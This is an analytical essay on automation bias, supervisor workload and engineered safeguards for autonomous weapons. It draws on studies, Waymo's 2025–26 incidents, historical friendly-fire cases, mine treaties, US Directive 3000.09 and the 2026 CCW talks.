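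Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's military academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the first survey. In the easier rounds, when the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8 percent of the time and the civilians 18 percent. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answers if they had been told that the adviser had been extensively tested, while this made little difference to the civilians.

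Training may explain the difference, but other factors might too. The cadets took the test three years later than the civilians, knew more about AI, and were better at recognising the aircraft, getting 77 percent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 percent. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI.

They also reported that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, which would make distrust a bigger problem than deference. This figure is doubtful because it is supposed to cover only rounds in which the AI contradicted a person's first answer, but the totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are about what you would get by counting all the easier rounds with AI advice. In some of the "rejections", people were probably keeping an answer that the AI agreed with.

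Other studies disagree about how common automation bias is. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task, while all four that found none used experts doing familiar work. In a pilot study reported in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a group of mostly nurses accepted half of the wrong recommendations, though on average they trusted these less than the correct ones. By contrast, 223 dermatologists in a 2025 study relied little on AI.

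Weapon operators should make fewer errors than online workers because they are trained and have a great deal at stake. But the radiologists had both advantages too, and they still made errors. Expertise lowers the error rate, but nobody can predict by how much for a particular crew without testing that crew.

### One person, many machines

The problem grows when one person supervises several machines. How long a machine waits for an answer depends on the supervisor's load, the share of their time that questions take up. If questions arrive at random and take varying times to answer, the standard result for a queue is:

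*Average wait = average answer time × load ÷ (1 − load)*

Suppose each machine sends its supervisor one question an hour and an answer takes a minute on average. With 30 machines, the supervisor is busy half the time and the average wait is one minute. With 54 machines, the supervisor is busy 90 percent of the time and the average wait is nine minutes. If something makes the original 30 machines send questions three times as often, 90 questions arrive every hour and the supervisor can answer only 60. After two hours, a new question waits about an hour.

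When a weapon is seconds from its target, a one-minute wait is far too long, so the supervisor has to be free when a request comes in. A supervisor with 30 machines would be busy half the time. To be free 95 percent of the time, they could supervise only three.

San Francisco had a backlog of this kind on 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to about a third of the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a remote employee before crossing. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a sharp rise in requests created a backlog that delayed the answers. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo manager Chinmay Jain told city officials that the cars had managed well at first. The requests overloaded the system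 as the blackout continued into the evening.

City officials counted nearly 1,600 Waymo stoppages of at least two minutes, and people had to move more than 60 cars by hand, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Some of those cars may just have been stuck in traffic. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, reported that Waymo vehicles delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and in one case emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The same event also overwhelmed the second group of people the company had for emergencies.

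Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. Each car's request was reasonable, and Waymo had enough staff for normal days, when requests arrive separately, but the blackout made hundreds of cars send the same request at once. A fleet of armed drones could overload its supervisors in the same way when it meets snow or a new kind of decoy, and they would then be busiest when the software was least reliable.

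The cars waited for an answer, which blocked roads but kept them out of dark junctions they were unsure about. A weapon that needs approval would also wait, and its operators would only miss attacks, but a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects would carry out every attack still in the queue.

Waymo's main remedy was to give its cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross intersections more decisively. That is sensible for traffic lights, but a military that did the same with its weapons would be reducing human control because it had too few supervisors. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher who has advised the American road safety regulator, wants companies to keep backup remote staff for such emergencies, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). That keeps people in control, but companies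 must pay staff who are idle most of the time, and idle staff have the same attention problems as anyone who monitors a system.

### Driverless cars and cars with a human monitor

*As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries, according to the company's own figures. The article also covers a CNN investigation that found new kinds of problems, including close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

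Those figures compare software with human drivers. To learn whether monitors help, researchers would need to compare the same software with and without a monitor. Companies usually put a person behind the wheel while their software is immature and remove the person once they trust it, so cars with monitors tend to have worse software. A 2015 University of Michigan study, discussed in CNA (2018), found that self-driving test cars were five times as likely to be in a crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. Comparing those test cars, which had a person at the wheel, with today's driverless taxis would make the monitor look harmful, but the difference comes from a decade of engineering.

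California's regulator has decided that Waymo's cars should have a human monitor on freeways, at least for now. On 5 November 2026, three of the cars drove into a closed work zone on Highway 101, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The regulator called the cars an "imminent hazard", according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026), and barred the company from running them without drivers on the state's freeways. Waymo may still test there with a human safety operator in the driver's seat, the Israeli news site Ynet reports. Waymo then took its taxis off freeways in all its markets, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). The company said that nobody was hurt and no car hit anything.

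Ynet also reports that at least 13 Waymo cars entered closed work zones in April and May, seven of them around San Francisco on a single day, evidently because of a shared fault. During one trip in May, a passenger said, the car crossed a line of cones and kept driving at speed for about 20 seconds before leaving the freeway. A person in the driver's seat could have braked in that time. A company representative contacted the passengers afterwards.

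The safety record of driverless taxis is hard to transfer to weapons. Taxis drive the same streets every day, so a company can collect millions of miles of evidence in the conditions where it will use them. Few people on those streets are trying to make the software fail. If the software can't interpret a scene, the taxi can stop, which is usually safer than driving on, though it may block an ambulance. A circling drone doesn't have that option. Most importantly, a taxi has to avoid hitting anything, whereas a weapon has to hit the right target. Good crash figures suggest that software can recognise pedestrians in ordinary conditions, but they aren't evidence that it can decide which people to attack.

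### The case for judging results

Some people who know all this conclude that militaries should rely less on human control. The roboticist Ronald Arkin bases his argument on how badly soldiers sometimes behave. A frightened soldier may shoot at a movement in a doorway because waiting could be fatal. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its designers could make it hold fire until it had clearly identified its target. It would not get angry, take revenge, or distort new evidence to fit what it expected. Arkin argues that robots might one day follow the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly.

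CNA makes a related argument from American combat records. Misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In major combat in Iraq in 2003, 19 of 109 American casualties, or 17 percent, came from fratricide. In each of these cases, people made the decision to attack:

| Attack | What the attackers believed | Whom they hit | How they learned the truth |
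|---|---|---|---|
| Nasiriyah, Iraq, March 2003 | No friendly troops were north of a bridge | US Marines, killing at least ten | Someone suspected friendly fire after about 20 minutes |
| Basra, Iraq, March 2003 | The vehicles were Iraqi and carried orange rockets | British soldiers, killing one and wounding four | Red smoke and a radio message |
| Uruzgan, Afghanistan, February 2010 | Three vehicles were carrying enemy fighters | Civilians, with 23 casualties | Pilots saw brightly coloured clothes |
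| Kunar, Afghanistan, May 2011 | Armed men were preparing a position | Girls cutting grass with sickles, killing one and wounding four | Police told them an hour later |

The Uruzgan attack is the hardest case for supporters of remote supervision. A Predator drone watched the vehicles for about three and a half hours, and analysts watching the video reported seeing children, but their reports never reached the soldiers who made the decision. CNA also cites a study which found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused civilian casualty incidents at ten times the rate of strikes by crewed aircraft. It blames complicated chains of command, poor sharing of information, and careless procedures that forces adopted because they trusted the drones' precision. CNA limits this finding to that time and place, but it shows that live video and a person who can call off the attack are not enough to protect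 civilians.

But the same cases also support human supervision. The pilots in Uruzgan stopped firing because of the colour of people's clothes, a clue that a programmer might never have thought to include in a target profile. The pilots at Basra stopped when they received the message. People got the first shots wrong and then prevented more, which is what Scharre expects of a person who can step in. At Nasiriyah, though, the Marines endured at least eight attacks before the firing stopped.

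CNA proposes that diplomats focus on how often weapons hit the wrong people rather than on whether a person makes the final decision. States would compare autonomous weapons with others on that measure. If the autonomous ones did better, using them might count as a "feasible precaution", a step the laws of war require attackers to take to protect civilians. CNA would begin with simpler settings, such as air defence and underwater warfare, and move to harder ones as experience builds.

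One proposal is to keep people in the process but have them do more of their thinking before the moment of firing. After 2009, the international force in Afghanistan studied normal civilian activity in an area before an operation and placed snipers in advance so that troops would need fewer heavy weapons. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

This is good evidence for early checks. But the planners of the Minab strike had time for early checks and missed the school, and a military that relies only on such checks has no other safeguard when they fail. The proposal also depends on figures that militaries rarely publish and that trials can't supply for rare faults. And a lower average can hide a worse disaster, as the 200-attack example showed. Supporters can fairly reply that nobody has measured how well human control works either.

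The most persuasive argument for autonomous weapons compares them with weapons that cannot detect what they are about to hit. An artillery shell explodes wherever the crew aimed it, whoever is there. A shell that could check for a tank and fall harmlessly if it found none would probably kill fewer bystanders. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) traces a long line of devices that moved work from the operator into the weapon, from Second World War bombsights to laser guidance, satellite guidance and now target-recognition software. Each step was supposed to make attacks more precise.

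The comparison depends on what the new weapon replaces. If it replaces shells fired at the same coordinates, the ability to refuse is a clear gain. If it replaces a piloted drone, bystanders lose someone who might have noticed them. The gain also shrinks if commanders use the new weapon in places where they would never have risked firing artillery.

CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defenses mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on the morning of 2 March 2026, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. The statement does not identify the weapon or how much its crew relied on a computer. Without those details, the accident fits neither side's argument well and counts only as another case of fratricide in crowded skies.

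### When people doubt the machine

The best-known reply to the argument for machines is the story of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at an early-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Petrov correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had apparently triggered the warnings.

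Petrov reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he had no confirmation from ground radar. His doubts came from information outside the warning system. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had no comparable information.

A supervisor who wrongly doubts the machine can also get people killed. In 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Arkin cites the case as an example of people forcing evidence to fit the story they expect. Petrov also overruled a machine, but his outside knowledge made an attack seem less likely, while the Vincennes crew expected one. A right to overrule the machine is safest when the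 supervisor may use it only to stop an attack, because wrongly doubting a correct target then leads to a missed shot rather than civilian deaths.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a platoon leader in Afghanistan in August 2009. He authorised his soldiers to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the same enemy position. The fire hit the wrong place, and two of his own soldiers were wounded. He thinks software might have flagged contradictions he missed, but he still thinks a person should decide, at least in close combat on the ground. A figure in a window may be hanging out washing or preparing to shoot, and he believes software lacks the understanding of intent needed to tell which. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean.

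The evidence supports his proposal better than his confident claims about what software will never do, since recognition programs already outperform people on some visual tasks. If a machine looks for reasons not to fire and a person must agree before the weapon fires, either of them can prevent a mistake. If the machine instead proposes an attack and proceeds unless the person objects, a single tired supervisor can let every error through.

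### Supervision that is more than a rubber stamp

Kahn warns that putting a person in front of a machine can create false security, and that human control can make things worse. Her example is the catapult launch of an F/A-18 from an aircraft carrier. The flight manual tells pilots to keep their hands off the stick because the computer sets the right angle more reliably, but they still monitor the launch closely. She argues that militaries are better able than most companies to shape how people and machines work together, through testing, rules and training.

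*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions if correcting them took extra effort. A weapon's controls should therefore make refusing a target at least as easy as approving it. A design that requires the operator to type a justification to refuse but press only one button to approve favours attacking.

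Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require that people have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for urgent defence. It argues that with less time, supervision becomes a rubber stamp. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports mixed results on whether hurrying people makes them defer more, and the effect may depend on the task.

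Five seconds is also very short, enough to press a button but hardly enough to open a second source of information. The crew who spared the Serbian church took nine seconds, and participants in the aircraft survey had seven or ten to answer an either-or question about a single picture. A minimum would still rule out the worst arrangements, in which no supervisor could react.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists ways to keep supervisors alert. Managers can rotate people between tasks, make them practise regularly without the machine, watch for approval rates that gradually rise as people tire, and plant errors to see whether anyone catches them. The paper is about AI agents in general, and nobody has shown that the full set would work for weapon crews under fire.

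Planting errors looks the most useful. If a supervisor who would meet one real error every 200 days also met one planted error a day, careful checking would turn up an error every day. Commanders would also learn how many errors each supervisor catches, which they can't learn from accident reports. The method suits a weapon that waits for approval, since the system can discard the planted target whatever the supervisor decides. It is dangerous with a weapon that fires unless somebody objects, because the designers must be certain that the weapon will ignore the planted target if the supervisor isn't paying attention.

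## Time limits, self-destruction and rules for weapons that cannot be recalled

Links fail and supervisors lose concentration, so engineers also build in limits that work when nobody is watching, some as simple as a clock. These limits can reduce how many wrong objects a weapon encounters and how long it stays dangerous, but they don't help it recognise its targets. Other safeguards keep a person involved and set what happens if that person does nothing.

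| Safeguard | Fault it contains | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | A weapon goes on searching after the situation has changed | A wrong attack in the first minutes |
| Area limit | A weapon strays into places nobody checked | Wrong objects inside the area, or a weapon that has lost its position |
| Limit on target types | A weapon attacks things that civilians also own | Lookalikes, decoys, and people beside a real target |
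| Self-destruction or self-deactivation | A weapon stays live after its mission | Anything that happens before the mechanism acts |
| Abort by default | An attack goes ahead after the link has failed | A supervisor who confirms by reflex |
| Approval for each attack | A weapon repeats the same mistake | An operator who believes the same false information |
| Overlapping checks by software and a person | An error that only one of them makes | An error that both make |

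### Limits on time, area and targets

A weapon that searches for its own targets can attack only what it comes across, and planners can estimate how much ground that is:

*Area searched = speed × width of view × time*

Suppose a drone flies at 40 metres per second and searches a strip 200 metres wide. In two and a half hours, about as long as a Harpy can fly, it covers 72 square kilometres if it never searches the same ground twice. If every two square kilometres hold one civilian vehicle that its software might mistake for a target, the drone has 36 chances to make a mistake. A ten-minute limit cuts that to between two and three. Confining the drone to a box of four square kilometres would limit it to about two such vehicles, however long it circled, as long as no others drove in.

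That last condition is why planners need to limit both area and time. They can check a small area against a recent photograph before launch, but the photograph goes out of date while the drone is flying. An area that is empty at noon may have a column of refugees in it by two o'clock. A sea mine is the extreme case because it covers a tiny area for years.

An area limit also depends on accurate positioning, which jamming can disrupt, as probably happened to the Ukrainian drones that came down in the Baltic states. A time limit still works under jamming, but it is a weak safeguard for long-range weapons. A drone that takes four hours to reach an oil terminal needs a limit of at least four hours, and in that time it could reach a neighbouring country instead.

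Planners can restrict what the weapon attacks as well as where. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Many other objects are lawful targets only while an army uses them. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers but goes back to carrying civilians before the strike.

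This restriction would have ruled out the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia. It would also rule out a lot of military targets, because soldiers often travel in ordinary vans and pickup trucks. An army that relies on drones to hunt them would lose much of the drones' benefit. The restriction also wouldn't protect people standing next to a battle tank.

Another option is to limit how many attacks a weapon may make before it needs a person's approval to continue. If that limit were one attack for each of the 50 faulty drones in the earlier example, they could make at most 50 wrong attacks without approval, instead of 200.

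None of these limits would have helped at Minab, where the missiles hit the place that planners had chosen.

### Mines, torpedoes and clocks

During and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, loose naval mines sank neutral ships in East Asian waters. The eighth Hague Convention of 1907 therefore banned unanchored contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stopped controlling them. It also required anchored mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose from their moorings, and torpedoes to become harmless if they missed.

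In modern terms, the rule on unanchored mines is a time limit that starts when human control ends. The rule on anchored mines backs up the area limit set by the cable, which keeps the mine in one place. If the cable breaks, the mine must become harmless.

The convention had weak points. It applied in a war only if every country fighting had joined it. States that did not yet have suitable mines only promised to convert their stocks as soon as possible. The convention also set no acceptable failure rate, so it was unclear how many mines could stay live by accident before a navy had broken the rule.

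The mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states amended in 1996, sets numerical limits for anti-personnel mines that armies scatter by artillery or from aircraft. No more than 10 percent of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it, usually when its battery runs down, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

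If an army scatters 10,000 mines that just meet the standard, all of them can kill a passer-by on the first day. After a month, up to 1,000 will not have blown themselves up. The backup has to disable about 99 percent of those, which leaves ten live mines after four months. The ground still contains some 990 dead mines, which clearance teams have to treat as live because they can't tell the difference.

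The protocol requires anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by other means either to have these mechanisms or to lie inside a marked and fenced area that military personnel monitor. The rule therefore requires either a built-in limit or human supervision. The following year, many states banned anti-personnel mines altogether in a separate treaty, which the United States and Russia never joined.

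Engineers can also measure how often a clock or battery mechanism fails, which is much harder to do for recognition software. About 3,000 trials without a failure would show that a mechanism fails less than once in 1,000 times. Temperature, damp and rough handling affect the result, but engineers can reproduce these on a test range, and the mechanism works the same way whether the truck in front of it is military or civilian. Being able to test these mechanisms this way is a strong reason to fit one to any weapon that cannot be recalled.

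Relying on a flat battery to disarm a weapon works less well for drones than for mines. A mine stays where it is when its battery runs out, but a drone in flight falls, and its warhead may still go off on impact. Designers therefore have to make the warhead safe separately, and even then the falling aircraft can hurt someone.

### When silence means stop

Designers can set a linked weapon to break off its attack unless it receives an order to continue. Like a Patriot in semi-automatic mode, it will not attack if its supervisor falls asleep. It also stops if the link fails.

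Breaking off by default when the link is lost protects bystanders well, but it makes jamming an easy defence. Suppose an army launches 100 drones, jammers cut the link to 60 of them, and 2 percent of the attacks would have been wrong. The rule stops all 60, which on average prevents 1.2 wrong attacks and 58.8 proper ones, or 49 proper attacks for each mistake avoided. A commander might accept that trade-off in a city, but most would not along a front where few civilians remain. This helps explain why both armies in Ukraine have put so much effort into software that finishes the attack without an operator.

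The strictest version of the rule makes the weapon wait for approval before each attack. Scharre calls this a natural fail-safe, and it limits repeated attacks better than any other safeguard here. But it gives no control over a missile already in the air, which still needs a limit on its flight.

### Two checks on every shot

The C-RAM base-defence gun fires only if both its software and its operator allow it. Shells that miss their target self-destruct in the air so that they don't land intact on the neighbourhood around the base.

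Suppose the software fails to protect one friendly aircraft in 1,000, and the operator overlooks one in 20. If the two errors are independent, both checks fail for one aircraft in 20,000. If the operator's screen shows only the software's conclusions, as it did for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, the operator will probably miss the same aircraft, and the combined failure rate rises towards one in 1,000.

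Two checks also block more of the shots that should be fired than one does. If the software wrongly blocks 2 percent of them and the operator wrongly refuses 5 percent, the gun doesn't fire at about 7 percent of incoming shells. Extra safeguards can also confuse the people who use them, as the standby rule for Patriot launchers did.

C-RAM works as well as it does partly because its job is narrow. It defends a fixed place and shoots at objects that don't look like anything a civilian owns. A drone far behind enemy lines would have to rely mainly on time limits, geographic boundaries and an approval given before the link went down.

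### What the Pentagon requires

The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 already contains several of these ideas. It requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. Weapons must complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must end the attack or get further instructions from its operator before continuing, which is a form of abort by default.

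The rule on lost communications applies to semi-autonomous weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles. If the link weakens or fails, the weapons may pick only targets that an authorised operator has already selected, so they have to "fail safe" in Scharre's sense. Operators must also have controls they can easily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. After a software change, testers must check that the safety features still work.

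Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces may use them. Supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt as long as they fire only at objects. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

These requirements are loose because the directive sets no maximum time or area. A weapon that searches a whole province for eight hours complies if its commander intended that. The rule on lost links doesn't restrict a weapon that officials have approved as autonomous, and the directive doesn't require that anyone be able to recall a weapon after launch. It leaves those choices to commanders and reviewers, who know the mission. A fixed ten-minute limit, for example, would make little sense for a weapon hunting warships in mid-ocean.

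The presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive, so some of these requirements may not last. On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which the department is building to use such weapons on a much larger scale. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters and start operating by 1 October 2027.

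Creating a command of this kind requires legislation from Congress. But the memo, which two officials issued on 30 November, adds that if Congress doesn't act, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. The command's mission would be to build cheap uncrewed weapons quickly and in large numbers. The passages that Vincent quotes don't mention testing or human control, though the memo is only one page long and is about deadlines. Reviewers may still come under pressure to approve the weapons quickly, because the command is meant to deliver them fast.

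### The text that experts agreed in September

Diplomats have been discussing international rules under the CCW, which also contains the mines protocol. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus. A group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS) spent three years on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons.

By December 2025 the group had provisionally agreed on a draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which states should ensure through measures such as these:

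- A responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- A bar on the weapon significantly changing its own mission without a person, including by learning during the mission.
- Timely deactivation "and/or" a mechanism by which the weapon destroys, deactivates or neutralises itself.
- A defined perimeter, with military objects as the only targets.

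Because of the "and/or", a weapon with a timer and no radio receiver could meet the standard. The draft thus treated recall and self-destruction as substitutes, much as the mines protocol treats supervision and self-destruction, even though a timer can't respond to a bus that pulls up beside the target.

Most of this was still under negotiation in the last week of talks. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep a paragraph in the new draft that included operational limits, human control over any change of target or mission, and the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

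The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after late changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the report. The final version affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It no longer refers to the design and development of weapons, to ethical considerations, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability.

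That list of losses does not include the operational limits or the deactivation clause. A few days later, the group's chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, also told delegates that the adopted text specifies how people exercise control. His remarks appear in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting. Both provisions therefore probably survived in some form, though perhaps in softer wording than in the drafts.

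Losing the references to predictability and reliability is serious for weapons that nobody can recall, because people can control them only by predicting what they will do. In August the ICRC had called these requirements essential to meaningful human control. One related provision seems to have survived. It prohibits using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. Turkey's delegate still listed that paragraph among the mandatory ones a few hours before the adoption.

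According to a United Nations transcript of that meeting, Turkey's delegate also said that the text's references to control created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Turkey joined the consensus on this understanding. Other states may read the text more strictly, but the report is not binding, so it does not oblige Turkey to adopt a stricter reading.

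In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers built it for. A gun that can choose its own targets would apparently be covered even if its crew normally approves each shot. A weapon falls outside the definition if people pick out the particular formation of vehicles it attacks, but inside if they give it only a category to search for. This is close to the American distinction. A missile aimed at fixed coordinates is therefore outside, even if no one can recall it, so the talks do not cover the kind of weapon that hit the school in Minab.

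### The November compromise

The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended before dawn on 21 November. Khaama Press reports that seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding agreement. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) puts the number of supporters at nearly 100. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, and under the consensus rule a single objection can block a proposal.

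The conference settled on the word "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Experts now have two years to draft an instrument and recommend what legal force it should have. It could still become a binding protocol.

The opponents did not all behave alike. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, relays diplomats' complaints that Russia deliberately stalled the talks, while the American delegates looked for wording everyone could accept. It also lists South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement.

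### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit, ban those that target people, and restrict the rest. It supports the second ban because it finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which weapons that target people would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks. A sensor that detects people by their shape also detects soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also worries that police forces or armed groups would get hold of these weapons.

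All other autonomous weapons would face limits like those above, including the restriction to objects that are military by nature. A News reports that the ICRC said after the conference that states had missed an opportunity, and pointed to a resolution a month earlier in which 163 states had called for negotiations at the United Nations.

The United States and Russia reply that the laws of war already apply to every weapon. An attack that fails to distinguish soldiers from civilians is illegal whether a person or a program aimed it. Russia's delegate told the September preparatory meeting that there were no convincing arguments for new restrictions, that such weapons could reduce the harm of war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that both countries prefer national guidelines and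 that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgement.

The case against a new treaty has some merit. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds under existing law for calling the Minab strike a war crime. A rigid new rule could also forbid a shell that checks for a tank before exploding while allowing one that explodes without checking. And a national policy like Directive 3000.09 is more detailed than anything 128 governments are likely to agree on.

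The history of mines counts against the claim that general principles are enough. Attacks that strike soldiers and civilians indiscriminately were already illegal in 1996, yet governments still found it useful to agree on numerical limits for mines of 30 days, 120 days and one in 1,000. Existing law does not say how long a drone may search or over how large an area, so each military decides for itself, and a government can loosen its own policy as easily as it adopted it. Austria warned at the September meeting that a patchwork of national interpretations could undermine the law.

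Numerical time limits would be harder to enforce for drones than for mines. An inspector can test the timer of a captured mine and assume that others from the same factory work the same way. A drone's time limit may be a line of software that its crew can change before the next flight. A treaty could require a physical timer, but every army would have to trust that its opponents had not removed theirs.

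States that want stricter rules could also write a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for cluster munitions in 2008. It would not bind governments that stayed out, almost certainly including Russia, which already flies drones that nobody can recall. The two years given to the CCW experts end in late 2028, about a year after the Pentagon's new command is due to start work.
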